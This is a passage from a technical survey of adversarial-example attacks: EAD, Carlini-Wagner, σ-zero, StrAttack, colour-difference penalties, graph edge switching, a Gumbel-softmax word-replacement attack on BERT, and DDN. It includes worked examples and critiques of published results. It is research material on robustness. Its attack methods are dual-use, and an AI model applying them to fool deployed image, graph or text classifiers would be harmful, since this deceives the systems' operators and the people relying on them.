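As printed, the algorithm uses β as the threshold instead of αβ, where α is the step size. An entry then stops changing when the slope of the smooth part of the objective along that entry equals β/α, so the true L1 weight is β/α. With Chen and colleagues' usual β of 0.001 and initial step size of 0.01, the true weight starts at 0.1, a hundred times its nominal value, and rises as the step size falls.

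Both EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image with a random target class. The average distances were:

| Dataset and attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| MNIST, EAD (elastic-net rule) | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| MNIST, EAD (L1 rule) | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD (elastic-net rule) | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
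| CIFAR-10, EAD (L1 rule) | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, EAD (elastic-net rule) | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet, EAD (L1 rule) | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

On MNIST, EAD's elastic-net rule cut the L1 distance by 23% with almost no increase in the L2 distance. On ImageNet, its L1 rule cut the L1 distance by 82%, but the L2 distance more than doubled and the largest single change grew almost tenfold. The L1 reductions come from the penalty rather than the new algorithm, because EAD with β = 0 gave nearly the same distances as the Carlini-Wagner attack.

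Increasing β reduces the L1 distance only up to a point. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the mean L1 distance fell from 11.03 at β = 0.00001 to 5.15 at 0.005, then rose to 6.57 at 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel can leave its original value only if its slope exceeds 5, so many useful pixels stay unchanged.

"EAD: Elastic-Net Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Examples" tested whether perturbations made for an undefended MNIST network would fool a defensively distilled one. At its best κ, EAD succeeded for 98.6% of random targets and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 87.4%. For the hardest target class, EAD's best rate was 87% and Carlini-Wagner's was 30.5%. EAD's best result used a longer perturbation, with an L2 length of 5.76 against 4.98, but EAD also did better at similar lengths, reaching 95.2%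 at a length of 4.81 with κ = 40. This is fairly good evidence that L1 perturbations transfer better between these two networks, though it comes from a single small dataset.

The Lp norm, (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), can also be used with p between 1 and 2. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in fixed-budget attacks on nine architectures and four datasets. For each p, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its usual value. Perturbations became smoother as p rose to about 1.4. Sparsity, measured by how unevenly the change was spread over the pixels, peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1.

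Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to a change of algorithm between p = 1 and p = 1.01, since the algorithm for p = 1 gave less sparse results on most models. This explains the low value at p = 1, but not why sparsity on adversarially trained networks was higher at p = 1.3 than at p = 1.01, since both used the same algorithm. Sparsity can still depend on the solver as well as the norm.

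### L∞ and the falling threshold

The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so the other pixels can change by up to that amount without increasing the penalty. This makes it a poor penalty for gradient descent. Suppose the changes are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29. The penalty's gradient is (1, 0, 0), and a step that lowers the first entry to 0.28 leaves the other two as the largest. The loss, however, may push all three up at every step. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent soon oscillated between two poor solutions.

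They replaced the norm with a charge on every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.27, all three entries in the example have a slope of 1, so the penalty lowers them together. (The paper prints δ_i without the absolute value, which would let a pixel darken by any amount without penalty, so the intended term is presumably |δ_i|.) The threshold τ starts at 1. If a round ends with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution; otherwise it stops.

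Reducing τ to 0.16, the average distance on MNIST for a random target, takes about 17 steps of 10% each. These steps are rather coarse. Because the penalty is zero everywhere below τ, the final perturbation could be up to 11% larger than necessary, even with a perfect optimiser.

Carlini and Wagner's results were only slightly better than those of iterative gradient sign, a simple fixed-budget attack that takes repeated steps of equal size in every pixel. For random targets, their average distance was 0.16 against 0.19 for iterative gradient sign on MNIST, 0.013 against 0.014 on CIFAR-10, and 0.006 against 0.010 on ImageNet. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign had the smaller distance, 0.0078 against 0.0092, which contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks found closer examples on every dataset and distance measure.

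### L0 by freezing pixels

The L0 count has the same defect as the misclassification error, since it is flat except where it jumps. Carlini and Wagner avoid differentiating it by running their L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change, starting from the previous solution.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the result. For each pixel, multiply g_i by the change δ_i to estimate how much that pixel contributed.
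3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last success.

Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, and the loss has slopes of −0.1, −1 and −2. The contributions are 0.03, 0.2 and 0.1 in size, so the attack freezes the first pixel, although it changed the most. Choosing by the size of the change alone gave L0 distances 1.5 times higher. (The printed rule picks the smallest signed product, which here would be −0.2 and would freeze the most useful pixel. The accompanying explanation makes clear that the size should count.)

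The method is greedy and never unfreezes a pixel, so a smaller set of changed pixels may exist. It still changed far fewer pixels than the older attack, which picks pixels by their effect on the logits. For random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while two versions of the older attack changed 45 and 56 on MNIST and 58 and 110 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the older attack needs too much computation to run, the greedy method changed 410 of 89,401 pixels.

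### L0 by smoothing the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a function that has usable gradients:

L̂0(δ) = Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

With σ set to 0.001, the smoothed count records a change of 0.5 as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes how such a count acts like the squared L2 norm when σ is large and approaches L0 as σ goes to zero.

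The slope for one entry is 2δσ/(δ² + σ)², which peaks at about 20 when δ = 0.018 and falls to 0.016 when δ = 0.5. The penalty therefore pushes small changes strongly toward zero and has little effect on large ones, the opposite of squared L2. The drawback is that the distance penalty in this objective is non-convex, as is the loss.

For an input with d values and true class y, the attack minimises

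max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, 0) + (1 if the label is still correct, otherwise 0) + L̂0(δ)/d

This objective does not require a search for a penalty weight. Its last term is always below 1, and its first two terms add up to at least 1 while the attack is failing. Any success therefore has a lower objective value than any failure, so if a misclassified input exists, the global minimum is misclassified. The added 1 has zero gradient, so it does not directly help descent find a misclassified input. Once the input is misclassified, the loss is zero and descent only has to lower the smoothed count.

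Each of the 1,000 iterations has these steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a step, with an initial size of 1, and clip the input to its valid range.
3. Set to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, initially 0.3.
4. Reduce the step size. Raise τ slightly if the input is misclassified, and lower it if not.

The attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest nonzero entries. Unlike the L1 step, the thresholding in step 3 does not shrink the surviving entries. With a threshold of 0.1, the earlier vector (0.3, −0.12, 0.04) becomes (0.3, −0.12, 0). This thresholding is also the exact solution for an L0 penalty. The value of u that minimises ½(u − v)² plus a penalty of λ for any nonzero u is v if v² is greater than 2λ, and zero otherwise.

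Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of their attack separately on two CIFAR-10 networks. On one, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 input values. Without thresholding, it changed 3,070, because the smoothed count makes changes small but not exactly zero. Keeping τ fixed made almost no difference. They did not test thresholding without the smoothed count, so they did not measure how much the smoothed count itself contributes.

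The full attack compares well with others. The table gives the median number of changed values in untargeted attacks. Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack, in the middle column, starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

| Network | σ-zero | Boundary attack | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 16 | 19 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 11 | 16 | 90 |
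| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 800 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 5 | 7 | 460 |

σ-zero finds modestly smaller perturbations than the boundary attack and is much faster. On the ImageNet network, it took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 232 for the boundary attack. EAD's poor result is unsurprising because it minimises a mixture of L1 and L2, but it shows how loosely a convex substitute can approximate the L0 count.

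The solver also matters for L0. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ₀-sparse optimization problems* (2025) reports that, on 100 MNIST digits, the same penalty method changed an average of about 11 pixels with one solver and 29 with another. Gradient descent with hard thresholding changed about 17.

### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the box constraint:

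- Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips each pixel to the range 0 to 1. An optimiser with momentum, such as Adam, does not account for the clipping, so its next step may rest on a move that never happened.
- Clipping inside the objective lets the search variable leave the range but computes the loss on a clipped copy. Once a pixel is outside, the loss has no slope with respect to it. The distance penalty can still pull the pixel back, but the loss no longer indicates whether moving it would help.
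- The change of variables sets x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image.

In the change of variables, a pixel with value p has derivative 2p(1 − p) with respect to w. This is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01, and zero for pure black or white. A pure black pixel would also need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner widen the range slightly. Near-black pixels still start with small derivatives, although Adam partly compensates by adapting the step size for each variable.

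With the hinge on the logit margin, all three methods succeeded on every MNIST instance. The mean L2 distances were:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective clearly performed worst. Projection did as well as the change of variables or slightly better, so the expected problem with momentum had little effect in practice. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless chose the change of variables for their L2 attack.

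These figures may be squared distances. The square roots of the last row are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the paper's main evaluation of the same kind of attack. If so, squaring would explain why the two sets of MNIST distances differ by a factor of about two, and the gap between clipping and projection for random targets would shrink from 21% to about 10%.

The change of variables works less well for L1, because it rules out the shrink-and-threshold step. When Chen and colleagues used it with the elastic-net objective on MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27. With EAD, the same increase lowered it from 22.63 to 13.56. They conclude that the change of variables is inadequate for this objective.

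The comparison is not quite fair, because EAD's threshold makes its true L1 weight at least a hundred times larger. With the change of variables and β = 0.01, the L1 term on MNIST was about 0.2 and the squared L2 term about 4, so the L1 term could have little effect on the result. On CIFAR-10, where the two terms were of similar size, the L1 distance did fall, from 13.62 to 11.51.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

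Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the search treats it as continuous. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each value to the nearest whole number. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Rounding matters most when an attack makes very small changes to many pixels. The L2 attack on ImageNet had a mean distance of 0.96 for random targets, and each image has 268,203 colour values. If the perturbation were spread evenly, each value would change by 0.0019, and rounding would remove all of it. Real perturbations are uneven, so rounding removes only part of them. The fast gradient sign method at its common setting of 0.1 changes each value by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects the perturbation.

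A minimum-distance search is also vulnerable to rounding because it stops at the decision boundary, where a slight shift can restore the correct label. When rounding undoes an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search over whole-number pixel values, changing one value at a time. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates count only attacks that still work after rounding.

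They also report that on ImageNet they could obtain any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes each value by one level, or 0.0039. Their mean L∞ distances support this only for untargeted attacks, where the mean was 0.004. The mean was 0.006, or one and a half levels, for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely class, so many targeted attacks must have changed more than the lowest bit.

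## Penalties for structure and appearance, and relaxed discrete changes

Norms measure pixel changes as if the pixels were unrelated, but people see shapes, textures and colours. In an MNIST image, turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1, and so does changing all 784 pixels by about 0.036. A viewer will spot the white dot at once but may well miss the other change. Conversely, shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide vertical black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum of 1, yet the picture looks the same. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) repeats an earlier conclusion that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

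An attacker can therefore control where the changes fall or how they look by adding a term to the penalty form or replacing the norm. Each added term has a weight that must be tuned, and it usually makes the perturbation larger.

### Confining the change to a few regions

L1 and L0 penalties limit the number of changed pixels, but those pixels may lie anywhere. Xu, Liu and colleagues divide the image into small square groups of pixels and penalise the number of groups that change, using a convex substitute for the count:

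G(δ) = Σ_g ‖δ_g‖₂

Here δ_g is the part of the perturbation in group g. Suppose an image has two groups of two pixels. The perturbations (0.3, 0.4 | 0, 0) and (0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0) have the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ sizes, but G is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so the penalty is lower for the perturbation that stays within one group. Squaring the norms in the sum would make it equal to ‖δ‖₂², which does not depend on the grouping.

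Their attack, StrAttack, solves

minimise c · f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τG(δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the hinge on the logit margin with a confidence parameter. A single gradient step copes badly with so many terms. StrAttack therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each term its own copy of the perturbation and gradually forces the copies to agree. A main copy handles the loss. For each other copy, a list of numbers called multipliers records how far that copy has differed from the main one. Each round has five steps, the first three of which start from the main copy, corrected by the multipliers:

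1. The distance copy shrinks every entry by the factor ρ/(ρ + 2γ), where ρ sets how strongly the copies attract one another.
2. The range copy clips every entry to satisfy the box constraint and the limit ε.
3. The group copy multiplies each group by 1 − (τ/ρ)/length, where "length" is the group's L2 norm, or by zero if that factor is negative.
4. The main copy takes a gradient step on the loss while moving towards the other three copies.
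5. The multipliers grow by ρ times the remaining differences.

The third step applies the shrink-and-threshold step of the elastic-net attack to groups. With τ/ρ = 0.1, the group (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and shrinks to (0.24, 0.32), while (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05 and becomes zero. Without the multipliers, the copies would converge to a compromise that satisfied none of the terms exactly.

StrAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack both succeeded on every image with a random target class. The average sizes were:

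| Dataset and attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| MNIST, StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

StrAttack changed about a fifth as many values, with almost no increase in L2 size on CIFAR-10 but a 56% longer perturbation on ImageNet. The paper also claims a smaller L∞ size on CIFAR-10, but its own figures contradict this. When the groups overlapped, the L2 size on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.328, below that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises only L2, so the Carlini-Wagner search had not found the shortest perturbations. Overlapping groups need a separate copy of the perturbation for each group,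 or more than 200 copies on CIFAR-10.

Deleting the small changes from an ordinary perturbation does not achieve the same result as the group penalty. When Xu, Liu and colleagues reduced the Carlini-Wagner perturbations to as many changed values as StrAttack's, only 6.7% still worked. The StrAttack perturbations also fell more often on the parts of the image that the network relied on, with an overlap score of 0.77 against 0.65. The score describes the network, so it is only indirect evidence about what a viewer would notice.

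The main drawback is that the attacker has to tune γ, τ, ρ, a step size and the group size. Xu, Liu and colleagues also set c separately for each dataset. A larger ρ makes the copies agree sooner but usually gives longer perturbations.

### Smooth patterns

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation:

TV(δ) = Σ |δ_{i+1,j} − δ_{i,j}| + |δ_{i,j+1} − δ_{i,j}|

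Total variation is zero for a uniform change and large for speckled noise, so penalising it gives patches of even colour. Such patches are useful when a perturbation has to survive printing and photography, which blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The term is convex but not differentiable where two neighbours are equal, so it calls for smoothing or a splitting method like ADMM.

Penalizing total variation can increase the L2 size of a perturbation, even for a linear classifier. Suppose four pixels in a row have weights (3, 1, 3, 1) and the margin is 2. The smallest successful perturbation in L2 is (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), with an L2 size of 0.447 and a total variation of 0.6. With a heavy enough penalty, the solution becomes 0.25 for every pixel, which has no variation but a 12% larger L2 size. If the weights were (1, −1, 1, −1), a uniform change would not affect the margin,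 and too heavy a penalty would make the attack fail.

### Colour difference and learned distance

Equal steps in red, green and blue do not look equally large. CIELAB, a colour space meant to match human vision, describes a colour by its lightness L and two hue coordinates a and b. The simplest colour difference is the Euclidean distance between two colours in that space:

ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

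A later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects some of its errors. On a rough scale given by Rony and colleagues, people cannot see a CIEDE2000 difference below 1, see one between 1 and 2 only on close inspection, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. To use CIEDE2000 as a distance penalty, the attacker combines the differences over all pixels, for instance by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with this penalty. This version allows perturbations with larger norms that viewers still do not notice, and these cause more confident errors and transfer better to other networks.

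*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) measures the effect on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 99.27% of images with an average colour difference of 152.5. PerC-AL, which is designed around colour difference, succeeded on 98.78% with a difference of 90.6, which is 41% lower. But it changed the broad, smooth parts of the image more than twice as much (1.59 against 0.67 on the paper's measure). If the colour differences are root sums of squares over images of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical pixel differed by about 0.7 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.4 with PerC-AL. Both values are below the threshold of visibility, so the improvement may matter less to a viewer than the 41% reduction suggests.

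CIEDE2000 also makes the optimisation harder. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) notes that the formula is non-convex and slow to compute, and uses the CIELAB distance instead. That distance is an L2 norm in CIELAB coordinates, but the valid colours no longer form a box.

LPIPS, a learned distance, compares the internal features that a neural network computes for the two images. In outline, with φ_l for the features at layer l, it is

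D(δ) = Σ_l ‖φ_l(x + δ) − φ_l(x)‖₂²

with learned weights on the features. According to Rony and colleagues, its developers showed that it matches human judgements better than older measures of similarity. As a penalty it has two drawbacks. Each step needs a pass through a second network, and the penalty is as non-convex as the loss. The search may also exploit the second network's own errors and find a change that people see but the features miss.

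### Imitating the other class

The density term with which Biggio and colleagues revived their stalled attacks on neural networks rewards an input for resembling typical members of the other class:

minimise g(x′) − (λ/n) Σ_i exp(−d(x′, x_i)/h) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max

The x_i are n legitimate examples that the attacker has collected, and the sum estimates how common inputs like x′ are among them. The bandwidth h sets how quickly an example's weight falls with its distance from x′. In their test on PDF files, h was 10 and d counted the difference in keywords, so an example 10 keywords away had a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and one 50 keywords away had a weight of 0.007.

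The term helps where the classifier's score gives the search a poor direction. For example, it made evasion much more likely against a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Against a linear one, descent without the term already takes the most direct route, and adding it lowered the success rate because the detour used up the perturbation budget.

A test on handwritten digits shows another drawback of the density term. Biggio and colleagues changed a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. Without the density term, the result barely resembled a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The term thus makes an input look typical of the wrong class, which may make the change easier to see.

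The attacker must also match λ to the scale of the score. The gradient of the density term contains the factor λ/(nh), so with at most 50 examples and h = 10, Biggio and colleagues set λ to 500.

### Switching edges in a graph

Keyword counts are whole numbers, but a gradient step usually leads to a fraction. Biggio and colleagues suggest moving to the allowed neighbour that best matches the gradient's direction. Against a linear classifier, this adds the keyword with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then the keyword with the next largest. In another approach, relaxation, the attacker allows fractions throughout the search and rounds at the end.

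Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, apply relaxation to networks that classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and its neighbours. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations and the class is a paper's subject. The attacker may add or delete edges. Let b be 1 if two nodes have an edge and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if the attacker switches it. The new edge weight, as *Blackknife* (2026) writes it in a later attack, is

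w = b + (1 − 2b)s

With b = 0 this equals s, and with b = 1 it equals 1 − s. The relaxation lets s take any value from 0 to 1, so an edge can be partly present. The attack is a fixed-budget search over all the switches:

1. Take a gradient step on a surrogate loss summed over the nodes.
2. If the switches add up to more than the budget, subtract the same number from all of them and clip to the range 0 to 1, choosing that number by bisection so that the total equals the budget. With a budget of 1, for example, (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) becomes about (0.63, 0.33, 0.03).
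3. After 200 steps, treat each s as a probability and draw 20 graphs with whole edges. Discard those over budget and keep the one with the most errors.

With a budget of 5% of the edges, the error rate on the citation graph Cora rose from 18.2% to 28.0% with cross-entropy and 27.8% with a margin loss. On Citeseer, another graph, it rose from 28.9% to 36.0% with cross-entropy and 37.1% with the margin loss. A greedy attack reached only 25.2% on Cora and 34.6% on Citeseer. The margin loss compares probabilities, as did the losses that often failed on images. Comparing probabilities may weaken this attack less because the attacker needs errors on some of the nodes, not on one particular node.

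Xu, Chen and colleagues describe the sampled graph as near-optimal, but a comparison with other attacks cannot confirm this.

### Replacing words in a text

A text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a vector. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues replace each token with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The classifier then receives the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities. If a position is 60% "camel" and 40% "animal", its vector lies between those of the two words.

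To keep these mixtures close to real words, the attack adds random noise to the scores behind the probabilities and divides by a temperature before the softmax, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on one token, while the gradient remains usable. With the weight moved to the loss, the objective is

minimise c · (margin loss) + β · (fluency penalty) + (1 − similarity)

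The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability that a language model gives the text, so it is high for unlikely combinations of words. The similarity score compares the new text with the original using context-dependent vectors. Guo and colleagues tuned their settings on separate data, and the settings are equivalent to values of c and β between 0.005 and 0.05.

After 100 steps of Adam, the attacker draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first that fools the classifier. The attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, from 95.1% to 2.5% on news articles and from 97.3% to 4.7% on restaurant and shop reviews. An earlier attack that could only query the network lowered its accuracy on the news articles to 10.6%.

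A heavier similarity penalty makes the changes less drastic, but the attacker needs more samples to fool a different network. Without the fluency penalty, the texts tend to contain nonsense such as "accessrage negotiations". The attack can't insert or delete tokens, because the number of positions is fixed.

A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. In one example, a classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist. The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier's answer went from contradiction to entailment. The new answer is arguably correct, in which case the attack changed which answer was right and did not cause an error.

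### What rounding loses

The best relaxed solution is at least as good as the best whole-step attack, because the relaxed problem also allows whole steps. Rounding removes some or all of that advantage. If the loss were linear in the switches, the relaxed solution would have no advantage, because switching the edges with the steepest useful slopes would be optimal for the relaxed problem too. Rounding makes the attack worse because of curvature in the loss and interactions between edges.

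Suppose a single edge changes the margin to

m(s) = 1 − 5s + 4.5s²

The relaxed search settles at s = 0.56, where the margin is −0.39 and the attack seems to succeed. But the attack fails at both discrete choices, since the margin is 1 without the switch (s = 0) and 0.5 with it (s = 1). The slope at s = 0 is also misleading. Extrapolating from it gives a drop of 5 in the margin when the switch is made, but the actual drop is only 0.5.

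*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a bound on the damage. It concerns attacks on training data, but the inequality holds for any smooth objective F. If rounding moves the solution from r to r̂, then

F(r̂) − F(r) ≤ ∇F(r)ᵀ(r̂ − r) + (ξ/2)‖r̂ − r‖₂²

where ξ limits how fast the gradient can change. In the example, the gradient at s = 0.56 is zero and ξ is 9, so the bound is 0.89, exactly the increase from −0.39 to 0.5. The second term depends on how undecided the switches are. For 100 switches at 0.5 it is 12.5ξ, but for 100 switches within 0.01 of a whole value it is at most 0.005ξ. For networks of rectified linear units, whose gradient can jump, no finite ξ need exist.

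The method of rounding also matters. Drawing several samples and keeping the best, as both attacks do, recovers part of what rounding loses but also hides that loss, because the accuracy that Guo and colleagues report does not show how many samples failed before one worked. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead keeps the m largest switches, which always respects the budget but tries only one graph. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) warns against rounding after every step, because a switch that rises from 0 to 0.2 is rounded back to 0, so small increases never accumulate. Text must also be converted from tokens to characters and back. The tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the classifier may split into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid an attack.

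*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm instead of relaxation. The algorithm keeps a population of lists of edges to switch, combines the best lists, alters some entries at random and repeats. It needs no gradient, so it can minimise accuracy directly. Across the paper's experiments, it lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best previous attack. The main comparison was with PRBCD, which follows gradients over relaxed edges and then samples. The advantage was smaller on a graph of computer products, at 4.3 points with a budget of 1% and 1.9 points with a budget of 10%.

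The 11 points can't be attributed to rounding alone, because the two attacks also differ in their loss and their search. The choice of loss can have a large effect. In one genetic search with a budget of 5%, switching the objective to accuracy lowered the network's accuracy from 78.9% to 54.0%. But Akhondzadeh and colleagues doubt that the loss explains the whole gap, because their search did almost as well with a margin-based loss like PRBCD's.

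Their attacks on single nodes are better evidence that relaxation itself is the problem. PRBCD did better than the genetic algorithm when the attacker could switch only one edge, so that switches could not interact, but the genetic algorithm did better with two or more. With up to ten switches, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and the genetic algorithm on 2. Isolating the effect of rounding would require comparing the loss of the same relaxed solution before and after rounding.

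## Methods that adjust the weight or the distance during the search

The Carlini-Wagner attack restarts its search for each penalty weight c it tries. In Rony's tests, even with early stopping, it computed an average of 54,007 gradients on MNIST and took over 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card. A good starting value for c is hard to guess because the best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000.

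Some attacks avoid these restarts by adjusting the weight or the allowed distance as they run. DDN and FMN drop the penalty form and change the allowed distance after every step, so each is in effect a series of one-step searches with fixed budgets. ALMA and PDPGD still minimise a penalty form but change the weight at every step.

### A radius that grows and shrinks

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) is Rony's attack for L2 distance. It keeps the perturbation on a sphere of radius ε around the original image, and each iteration has four steps:

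1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image and rescale it to length α.
2. Add it to the perturbation (or subtract it, in a targeted attack).
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image is misclassified, and by 1 + γ if not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to 256 levels.

The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation. The radius starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and α falls from 1 to 0.01. With this γ, the radius can shrink to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, within 100 iterations. That is roughly the length of a perturbation that changes one pixel value by one and a half levels.

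Take the linear classifier with margin 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, whose closest misclassified input is at (0.24, 0.32), a distance of 0.4. The gradient always points along (0.6, 0.8), so the direction is right from the first step and only the radius changes. Without rounding or the box constraint, the search runs as follows:

| Iteration | Radius | Margin | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | −3.25 | yes |
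| 2 | 0.998 | −2.99 | yes |
| 19 | 0.417 | −0.085 | yes |
| 20 | 0.396 | 0.019 | no |
| 21 | 0.416 | −0.080 | yes |
| 51 | 0.4007 | −0.004 | yes |

After iteration 20, the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the search can come within 0.2% of the minimum even though each step changes the radius by 5%.

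If the direction is wrong, the gradient steps turn it. Suppose α is 0.5 and the attack still fails at the perturbation (0.5, 0). Adding the gradient step (0.3, 0.4) gives (0.8, 0.4), and rescaling to the new radius of 0.525 gives about (0.47, 0.23). The radius has grown by only 5%, but the margin has fallen from 0.5 to −0.35.

The cross-entropy causes less trouble here than in the penalty form. Its gradient may grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack, but step 1 normalises it. The loss also keeps changing after a success, but the radius still shrinks because step 3 uses only the predicted label. But normalisation does not correct a misleading direction. In the earlier three-class example, where maximising the cross-entropy missed an error, the gradient at the original input has no component along the first coordinate. DDN would therefore move only along the second and return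 a perturbation of length about 1, when 0.71 is enough.

In untargeted attacks on ordinary networks, the mean L2 distances were:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, full search | Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 1.592 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.986 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

All of these attacks succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. The 100-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a single c, tuned for each dataset. DDN with 100 steps came within 5% of the full search on MNIST and did better on the other two datasets. On ImageNet, it processed 1,000 images in under ten minutes.

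DDN's advantage over a short Carlini-Wagner run is larger in difficult targeted attacks. On MNIST, with the hardest target class for each image, 100 steps of Carlini-Wagner with a fixed c succeeded 31.7% of the time, while 100 steps of DDN always succeeded. The full Carlini-Wagner search also always succeeded, and it found perturbations about 2% shorter than 100-step DDN's.

DeepFool remains competitive on the ImageNet network. Its mean distance was 0.380, and its median of 0.266 was below DDN's best median of 0.319. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because DDN's figures are for images with whole pixel levels. Each changed colour value in such an image moves by at least one level, so a rounded perturbation of length 0.36 can change at most about 8,500 of the 268,203 values.

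DDN can also fail to find the smallest perturbation on robust networks. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, its mean distance was 1.84, compared with 2.08 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. But when Rony kept the shortest perturbation that DDN, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool found for each image, the mean fell to 1.69. DDN therefore overestimated the minimum distance by at least 9% on average.

### Four norms and an estimate of the boundary

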